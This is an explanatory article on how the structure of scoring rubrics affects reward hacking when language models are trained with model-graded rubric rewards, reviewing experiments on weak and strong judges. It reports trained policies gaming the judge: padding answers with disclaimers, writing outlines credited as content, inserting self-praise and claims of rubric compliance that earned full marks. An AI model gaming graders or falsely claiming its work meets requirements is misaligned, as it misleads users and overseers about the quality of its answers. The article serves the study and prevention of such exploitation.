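# How the structure of a scoring rubric affects reward hacking

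## What is a rubric reward, and which structural choices does it involve?

In language model training, a rubric is a list of requirements that a second model uses to score a response. Each requirement is called an item, and developers usually write or generate a separate list for each prompt. Rubrics come from education, where they set out the criteria for a grade. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace how AI researchers adopted rubrics to evaluate language models and later to train them.

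When the rubric score is used as a reward, training pushes the model being trained, called the policy, towards whatever raises the score, including behaviour that leaves the answer no better or makes it worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation, when the measured reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. How much of it occurs depends on what the items require and how well the second model checks them. It also depends on the rubric's structure, meaning how a designer divides the requirements into items and combines the verdicts into one number.

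### From a list of items to a training signal

Reinforcement learning has worked best on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known results or code with a test suite. Advice to a worried patient has no such check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used only rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. They warned that a model-assigned reward becomes easier to exploit as training continues, and in the last stage of their training they used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Rubric training still uses a model-assigned reward, but breaks one large judgment into many small ones to constrain it.

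In each training step, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Another language model, the training judge, gives a verdict on every rubric item for each response. A fixed rule combines each response's verdicts into a single reward. The learning algorithm then makes responses with higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. If the $G$ responses in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

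$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of the response receives this same advantage. A response above its group's average gains probability and one below it loses probability; a clipping rule, and often a penalty for straying far from a reference model, limit the size of each change. So only relative reward matters. A poor response gets reinforced if the others in its group scored worse, and a group in which all responses score the same teaches the policy nothing.

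The rule that turns verdicts into a reward is most often a weighted sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the version in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) amounts to

$$R(x,y)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{w_1 s_1(x,y)+w_2 s_2(x,y)+\dots+w_m s_m(x,y)}{W^{+}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of items, $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $s_i(x,y)$ is the verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for not met. Weights are positive for things the response should do and negative for penalty items, which describe bad behaviour, so a penalty item is "met" when the bad behaviour is present. The denominator $W^{+}$ is the sum of the positive weights, so a response that meets every positive item and no penalty item scores 1. The maximum replaces any negative total with 0.

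### Where the items come from

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI (2022), which applied one fixed list of principles to every prompt, and Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned written rules directly into safety rewards. Items tailored to a single prompt became prominent with HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries developed its 48,562 items for 5,000 mostly synthetic conversations. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points. As in the weighted sum above, the score divides the points a response earns by the maximum it could have earned from positive items (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

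*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format of HealthBench, which was built for testing, for use in training. Language models wrote the rubric items from reference answers for roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with 7.5 items per prompt on average. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them during training.

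Gunjal and colleagues sort rubric items into four categories, and much of the later work uses similar ones. Essential items cover critical facts and safety checks, important items cover key reasoning and completeness, optional items reward helpful extra depth or style, and pitfall items name common mistakes. For the weighted sum, they gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, in that order. They worded the pitfall items positively, so that avoiding a mistake earns credit.

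The instructions to the model that wrote the medical items define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid. But with these weights, a response that misses an essential item (1.0) can recover the whole loss by satisfying one important item (0.7) and one optional item (0.3).

### A baby with a fever

In an invented example, a parent writes that their two-month-old has a fever and asks what to do. This is close to a real test message in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, "My baby has a fever". The rubric for the prompt has eight items.

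| Item | What the judge checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | The response tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 5 |
| B | The response asks for the baby's temperature and for other symptoms | 2 |
| C to G | Five pieces of minor advice, one per item, such as dressing the baby lightly | 1 each |
| P | The response recommends aspirin | −4 |

The positive weights total 12. A response that satisfies everything except A earns 2 + 5 = 7 points, and one that satisfies only A and B earns 5 + 2 = 7, so both score 7/12. Only the second includes the advice to take the baby to a doctor. Making up for a missed important item by satisfying easier ones is called compensation.

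GRPO gives tied responses the same advantage. Suppose these two responses are in a group with a third that satisfies only A and a fourth that satisfies only C to G, both of which score 5/12. The average score is 6/12 and the standard deviation is 1/12, so the four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the answer without the referral as strongly as the answer with it. It also suppresses the response that gave only the referral as strongly as the one that gave only minor advice.

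The two responses still tie under a different version of the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds points for each penalty item a response avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 16. Both responses then score 11/16. An empty response would score 4/16 for not recommending aspirin.

### The choices open to the designer

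Item B is a compound item because it joins two requirements. A designer could split it into two atomic items, each with one requirement and worth 1 point. A response that asks for the temperature but not for other symptoms would then earn 1 point. Under the compound version it should earn none, although a judge may give credit anyway. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct their judges to mark an item as met only if every part of it holds, but the judge still has to notice the missing part.

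The designer also decides whether each item earns credit independently. A conjunctive group earns credit only if all its items hold. If A and B form such a group, worth 7 points together, the response that lacks only A drops from 7/12 to 5/12, while the short response with A and B keeps its 7/12. Under holistic scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score, a rating from 1 to 10 in the version by Gunjal and colleagues. They call this implicit aggregation and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Whether minor advice can make up for a missing referral then depends on how the judge weighs them.

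An essential item such as A can be given a heavier weight. If A counts 10 points, the positive total becomes 17, and the two tied responses now score 7/17 and 12/17. The response without the referral still earns credit, though, and GRPO will still reinforce it in a weak enough group. A gate is stricter because it withholds all other credit unless A is satisfied. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a gate that sets the reward to zero if any essential item scores below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if two or more essential items are only partly satisfied. The drawback under GRPO is that when no response in a group passes the gate, all of them score zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

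A penalty item can either subtract points or veto the whole reward. A response that satisfies A to G but also recommends aspirin scores (12 − 4)/12 = 8/12 under subtraction, which is more than the short, safe answer gets. Under a veto, it would get no reward. Items A to G are presence items, which a response satisfies by including something, while P is an absence item, which it satisfies by leaving something out. Adding text can therefore earn credit on A to G but never on P.

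The last structural choice is whether to judge each item as binary or graded. Suppose a response tells the parent to see a doctor if the fever lasts. With a binary judgment, the grader has to mark item A as met or not met. With a graded judgment, which has at least three levels, the grader could award half of the 5 points. Graded judgments give GRPO finer differences between responses in a group, but they also reward responses that only partly meet an item.

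These decisions interact. A compound item with graded judgments behaves much like two atomic items, and if a gate depends on a single binary verdict, one mistake by the judge can decide the entire reward. An experiment that changes several of these decisions at once can show that the combination works without showing which change was responsible.

### Telling exploitation from improvement

Training reward can rise because the policy gives better answers, because it exploits the judge's mistakes, or because the rubric omits the qualities that got worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus random noise, and describes reward hacking as training pressure that builds up on the bias term instead of on true quality. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers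 use three substitutes, each of which misses something.

One substitute is a set of stronger models, the reference judges, which apply the same rubric to the same responses but take no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues use three: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training iterations, they look at the items that the training judge has newly started to credit. Their exploitation rate is the share of those items, by weight, that all three reference judges reject. Because the rate counts only unanimous rejections, it is a lower bound on the credit that the reference judges dispute. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a simpler comparison every 20 steps, between the training judge and one stronger judge from a different model family.

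In the fever example, this method would catch a training judge that credits item A because the response remarks that fevers in babies can be serious. It would miss a response that plainly omits A but satisfies every other item, because every competent judge would give that response the same score, 7/12. The reference judges can also be wrong. When compared with human graders in medicine and science, they had macro-F1 scores (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100) of 79.4 to 81.3, which is about the level at which human graders agree with each other.

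Judges that see no rubric can catch what the rubric left out. They compare an answer from the trained policy with one from the original model, before training, and pick the better one. Padding, irrelevance and false claims then count even if no rubric item mentions them. But the verdict depends on the judge's own preferences, which differ between judges. In one comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answers to science questions in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3%, so a result from a single judge of this kind deserves little confidence.

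The remaining substitute is a set of items held out from training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* holds out HealthBench's physician-consensus items. For a case like the baby's, such an item might test whether the response states the emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. Because the same judge scores the held-out items and HealthBench's ordinary ones, any divergence between the two sets of scores comes from the content of the items. Held-out items still detect only the failures that their writers anticipated.

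A higher benchmark score is not in itself evidence of less hacking. HealthBench scores answers by a weighted sum of rubric items, so a policy that has learned to satisfy easy items in training will do the same on the benchmark. For this reason, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats the ordinary HealthBench score as the proxy under optimization, even though published work usually reports that score. Training and testing can also share a grader, as in the work of Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini for both and report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over a judge that rates answers without a rubric. Length also affects the score, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy presence items. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built on clinicians' real chats, adjusts for response length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this adjustment to each response before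 averaging.

Benchmark scores can still help detect exploitation. In a medical run with a weak training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the HealthBench score peak at step 200 and then decline while the training reward kept rising, which suggests exploitation. A rising benchmark score would be equally consistent with a better policy and with one that had only become better at earning points for rubric items.

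## How do models exploit rubric rewards in training?

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the fullest record of exploitation under a rubric reward. They trained two copies of a small model on the same prompts and rubrics, one scored by a weak judge and the other by a strong judge. During training, the weak judge gave more and more credit that stronger models rejected. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but the model trained with it also ended up writing answers that judges without a rubric rated below the original model's.

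### Training under a weak and a strong judge

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. The four main runs paired each domain with each of two judges and otherwise used the same settings.

To pick the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had several models grade responses from the untrained policy and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of the reference judges. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed with the majority on 92.1% of items in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini, the weak and much cheaper judge, agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Its mistakes were mostly lenient. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were wrong passes and only 4.4% were wrong failures. Wrong passes are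 more dangerous in training because the policy can learn to repeat whatever earned them.

To see how much of the policy's new credit came from such mistakes, the researchers computed the exploitation rate at regular checkpoints on a fixed set of 300 test prompts. For item $k$ of prompt $x$ at checkpoint $t$, let $c_{x,k}(t)$ be 1 if the training judge credits the item and 0 if not. The item is newly credited when

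$$n_{x,k}(t)=c_{x,k}(t)\,\bigl(1-c_{x,k}(t-1)\bigr)$$

equals 1. Let $j_{x,k}(t)$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject the item. With item weights $w_{x,k}$, which were all positive in these datasets, the exploitation rate is

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_{x,k} w_{x,k}\,n_{x,k}(t)\,j_{x,k}(t)}{\sum_{x,k} w_{x,k}\,n_{x,k}(t)}$$

Suppose the training judge in the fever example newly credits item A, worth 5 points, and item B, worth 2. If all three reference judges reject A and at least one accepts B, the rate is 5/7, or 71%.

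Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Other measurements show that the late training did damage. The rising share of undeserved credit would not establish this alone, because that share can also rise when the policy has made its real improvements and little deserved credit remains to be added. In the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward according to the reference judges rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then stalled and ended at 0.36, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. This run's HealthBench score also fell, losing a quarter of its earlier gain, whereas under the strong judge the score rose until step 350 and then roughly held.

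The low but steady exploitation rate under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is harder to interpret. That judge agreed with medical experts about as well as the three reference judges did, with a macro-F1 score of 80.2, so some of the credit that the reference judges dispute may reflect disagreement between equally good graders. GPT-4o-mini scored only about four points lower, at 76.3, but was exploited far more. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation in training.

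Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation of the weak judge. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers according to the reference judges, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. *Rubric Dropout* reports the same divergence between judges' scores with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, again trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On the hard subset of HealthBench, the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

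Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions, sampled ten responses per prompt, and computed the average log-probability per token that the policy assigned to each response with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The difference,

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

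is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, unprompted, what it would write with the rubric in view. Within each run this "self-internalization gap" tracked the reference judges' reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge it peaked in mid-training and then stalled or reversed, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop.

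In the same experiment, the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the reference judges when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score it reached without the rubric when trained under the weak judge. The policy could therefore already write text that satisfied most items. Training mainly had to teach it what to include when it couldn't see the rubric, but the weak judge rewarded vague mentions of the right content nearly as much as the content itself.

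### How undeserved credit arises

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited an item and all three reference judges rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the item and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on the structural reason for the mistake. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then sorted the sentences into categories. The fever examples in the table are invented.

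| Mistake by the training judge | Share of cases | What it could look like in the fever example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound item | 36.0% | Item B passes although the response asks only for the temperature |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | Item A passes because the response calls the fever worrying |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Item A passes because the response describes what doctors do about fevers |

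In most of the first group, 32.9% of all cases, the item joined two requirements and the response met only one. The rest of the group involved lists, such as a response that gave three symptoms when the item required four. The second group consists of cases where the response never made the required claim and the judge inferred it (17.9% of all cases) and cases where the response made the claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification (16.6%). An item that asks for advice and the reason for it arguably has two parts as well, so compound wording may have played a role in about half of all cases. These figures don't show whether splitting such items would help, since a judge can also misread an item with only one requirement.

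The grading prompt already required every part of an item, except examples after words like "such as", so better instructions may not stop the judge from giving partial credit. The judge also graded a whole rubric in one call, but that doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues had models grade medical items one at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

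GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of general limits in rubric grading rather than weaknesses of one model. The evidence is only suggestive, because the same two models described and sorted every case, and the way they did so could make different mistakes look alike.

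Stronger models still make mistakes of this kind. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4, one of the three reference judges here, passed a response on an item about software tests because some tests complied, ignoring others that did not. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a response for lacking a statement that the item did not require. Requiring all three reference judges to reject an item keeps one overly strict judge from inflating the exploitation rate, but it would not catch a mistake that all graders share.

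### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The second finding concerns the medical run with the strong judge, where the exploitation rate was low. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy's answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the three reference judges preferred the final policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. In 304 of the 432 pairs where neither majority vote was a tie, the judges favored the final policy with the rubric and the original model without it.

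The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, which were not used in training.

| Dimension | Medical test prompts: untrained | Medical test prompts: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
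| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. On the medical test prompts, all three judge models separately gave lower scores for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality, so the result does not depend on a single judge.

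The judges' preference for the untrained model depends somewhat on their prompt, which instructed them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes exactly the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. A judge with a more neutral prompt might have preferred the untrained model less often.

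A separate experiment supports the medical result but did not find the same effect in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two different judges compare a trained Qwen3-4B policy with its untrained version, without using rubrics. The judges preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs in medicine, but in 0.0% and 1.4% of pairs in writing. Rubric training evidently can improve writing even when the answers are judged without a rubric.

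### What the medical rubrics rewarded

To explain the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 items in the rubrics for the 500 medical prompts. Presence items, which rewarded facts, lists, disclaimers or a certain style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence items, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither class. The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or go off topic.

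During training, the weighted share of presence items that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence items slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual assertions, which carried almost half of the total weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so adding it doesn't require the specific knowledge that a factual assertion does.

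Responses grew during training from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers compared different checkpoints' responses to the same prompt, because hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors, which distorts comparisons across prompts. Responses that satisfied more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false barely varied with presence items satisfied (−0.01). Answers therefore seem to accumulate errors because they say more, while each claim remains about as reliable as before. Satisfying absence items was unrelated to length.

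Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the effects. They suggest that the milder decline on HealthBench fits its more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence items. But that balance can't explain why the ratings by dimension fell less, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them. A simpler possible explanation is that the answers to HealthBench prompts lengthened less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

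*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the medical decline to compensation under the weighted sum, where high scores on some items offset low scores on others, rather than to missing absence items. Adding penalty items would address the missing absence items, while fixing compensation would require a different way of combining item scores. The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues cannot show which explanation is correct because every run used the same weighted sum.

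### Which biases does a policy find?

Nobody knows all of a real judge's biases in advance, which makes it hard to study how a policy finds them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by planting a known bias. In its training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each response against the rubric. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds that feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score separately.

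In each run, the researchers planted a preference for particular words, polite closing phrases, a rigid response format, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on prompts from HealthBench or from VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The policy learned to exploit the preference in six of the eight combinations of preference and dataset. The researchers dated the onset to the step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between total reward and rubric score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the preferred feature.

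| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset of exploitation (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in responses that did the task well and in those that did not. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. In each dataset, exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. A plausible mechanism is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a polite closing at the end of a good answer becomes more likely along with the answer, even before the policy has learned anything about the bonus. With only three runs per dataset, though,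 this pattern needs more testing.

Once exploitation began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the word, tone and self-praise features in at least 95% of attempts but the rigid format in only 66%. The format also spread the most slowly, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected that speed. In the two combinations without exploitation, polite closings on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench, the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to find by chance.

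Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most harm. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores for the VerInstruct runs were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Because self-praise appeared so late, several hundred training steps without signs of reward hacking are weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

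CHERRL adds its bonus outside the rubric, so rewording or regrouping the items would not remove it. A real judge's bias instead affects the score through its verdicts on particular items, and some items are more susceptible to it than others. The experiment provides evidence about how policies search for weaknesses, but it does not test which rubric structures have fewer of them.

### Claiming to have met the rubric

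*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of self-praise that emerged even though no one had planted a reward for it. The study compared two ways of preparing Qwen2.5 policies for rubric training on science questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitated complete answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. In on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own responses and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both versions then trained with the same kind of rubric reward and the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

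After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or rubric compliance in 75.2% of responses from the policy that had started with fine-tuning and 1.7% of responses from the other policy. On a task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the first policy's response included claims that the derivation was complete, factual and at least 7,000 words long, and it received full marks. The second policy's response contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

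Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses under a stricter prompt, which required the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content item it passed. The first policy's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second policy's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Most of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and little came from a later check that the quotations were real. The judge, Qwen3-32B, could thus recognize the trick once a prompt described it. The researchers used the stricter prompt only for regrading and evaluation, so they didn't test whether a policy trained against it would have found a different trick.

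By this point the reward had also become less useful for training. In 41.2% of the groups from the first policy, all eight responses to a prompt had full marks. The policy learns nothing from the rubric score in such a group, and only other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for excessive length, can still separate the responses. A saturated score might look like success on a training chart.

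A further run suggests that the instruction to maximize the score was not the only cause of the problem. In this run, the larger model was told only to write a complete answer using the rubric. The fine-tuned policy increasingly wrote outlines, with instructions to discuss a topic or provide an example, and the judge gave credit as if the content were there. A search for such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses after 896 steps, though it can also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

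Wang and colleagues think the policy may have learned to claim compliance from the fine-tuning data. If the larger model's answers contained some of these claims, the policy would have learned to produce them, and reinforcement learning could then amplify whatever the judge rewarded. This would fit the CHERRL results, in which self-praise was easy to produce but became common only slowly in a policy with no prior tendency to use it. Two policies trained with the same rubrics and judge ended up with very different amounts of exploitation, so an experiment comparing rubric structures has to start both arms from the same model.

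### The judge's errors and the rubric's gaps

A response in the fever example could add three paragraphs of invented facts about infant immunity and still get full marks from a judge that grades every item correctly, because no item forbids invention. A more accurate judge would not fix this gap in the rubric.

The runs by Mahmoud and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the judge's errors contribute by comparison. In medicine, the overall rating from judges without a rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Replacing only the weak training judge with the strong one thus removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. The remaining decline is a loose upper limit on what the rubrics' content and the weighted sum could have caused, since the strong judge still made some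 errors and each figure comes from a single run.

Changing a rubric's structure can reduce the judge's errors without closing the rubric's gaps, or the reverse. Splitting item B in two might stop a judge from passing half an answer, but the policy would still lose no points for the invented paragraphs. Adding a penalty item for false claims would close that gap, provided the judge can tell that the claims are false. If it can't, the new item adds another unreliable verdict for the policy to exploit.

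## Should an item test one thing or several?

Item B in the fever rubric requires a response to ask for the baby's temperature and for other symptoms. A judge that finds the temperature question may pass the item on that evidence without looking for the rest. If the designer splits B into two atomic items, the judge has to decide separately whether the response asks about symptoms, and the temperature question no longer counts toward that decision. Chen and colleagues describe an atomic item as one where the judge answers "whether" and not "how much". When a response satisfies only half of a compound item, the judge has to decide how much is enough, even if it may only answer yes or no. Partial credit for compound items made up 36% of the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues collected, so the potential gain from splitting them looks large.

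Under the guidelines for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive domains, each item should test exactly one aspect. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta gave their rubric-writing model the rule of thumb that it can split most items containing the word "and". Their example of a bad item requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. The better version has one item for each fact. The rule has exceptions because some items with an "and" have only one requirement, such as giving the difference between a rectal and an armpit temperature.

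Splitting can also go too far. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) warn that applying atomicity literally makes the reward worse, and recommend the smallest unit that is still meaningful. Suppose an item requires the response to say that a temperature of 38 °C is an emergency in a baby under three months. If a designer split this into three items that check for the temperature, the age and the word "emergency", a response claiming that 38 °C is no emergency until the baby is three months old would satisfy all three. Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, base their advice on experience and didn't test it against an alternative.

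### What researchers have measured

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 284 software engineering tasks, with expert-written rubrics that average between 10 and 17 items depending on the type of task. Three strong models graded the same responses, giving verdicts on 1,306 items. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.74 and 0.84 for each pair of models. In a separate comparison with human graders on 200 verdicts, it was between 0.78 and 0.88. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 responses five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 items.

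Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the agreement between models to atomic, self-contained items, but they did not compare these with compound items. The models may also have agreed because they were strong judges, or because the researchers had removed any item that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Their grading prompt also includes instructions for items with several checks, so some of the items may have been compound. Repeatable grades can also be inaccurate, as when a judge passes every half answer.

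*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics at different levels of detail by preference accuracy, which is how often a judge gives the better of two responses the higher score. Qwen judges graded responses to HealthBench questions with no rubric, with five broad items such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 narrower items shared across many questions, or with items physicians had written for each question. The physicians' items gave the highest preference accuracy. Judges often passed both responses on the coarser items, which produced many ties.

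This result doesn't isolate the effect of atomicity, because the most detailed items were also the only ones written for the question at hand. This is a serious problem because a model wrote the bad responses to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so almost any item about the actual question would catch them, whether it had one requirement or two.

Shen and colleagues measured both preference accuracy and the outcome of training. In their method, a model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then writes a list of items. If more than two of the responses satisfy an item, the model splits it into two narrower ones. Filters then remove items that overlap with others, contradict them, or favor a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the method increased the average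 number of items per rubric from 7.4 to about 20. The table gives preference accuracy in percent on JudgeBench and on PPE, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric given to the judge | GPT-4o: JudgeBench | GPT-4o: PPE | Llama 3.1 405B: JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B: PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
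| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.7 points compares the last row with the first. The gain from the third row to the fourth, between 2.3 and 6.5 points, is a closer estimate of the effect of splitting, but that step combines splitting with filtering, and Shen and colleagues didn't test the two separately. Their method also splits any item that most sample responses meet, even one with a single requirement, such as "The response recommends a doctor."

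In training, a Qwen3-4B policy's reward rose by up to 160% with these rubrics and by 10% to 20% with rubrics from earlier methods. The percentages are based on different rubrics, and exploitation would also raise the reward, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the answers. On BiGGen Bench, a general test of text generation, the policy scored 82.8 with the full method, 79.2 with the unsplit rubrics and 77.9 before training. On the hard subset of HealthBench, it gained 16.0 points for instruction following and 12.5 for completeness, but only 5.5 for accuracy. Both benchmarks score responses against criteria written for each prompt, so some of these gains may only reflect skill at earning credit for rubric items.

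Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested whether judges grade atomic items correctly. They took 1,500 prompts with atomic items from HealthBench and another expert-written dataset. For each prompt, they prepared a response that satisfied every item, then edited it to violate only chosen items. The judge succeeded if it identified all the violated items and no others. With one violated item, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 26.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 33.9%. This standard is strict, since on a ten-item rubric, a judge with an independent 88% chance of grading each item correctly would get all ten right only 28% of the time. Even so, the results show that judges make many mistakes on atomic items.

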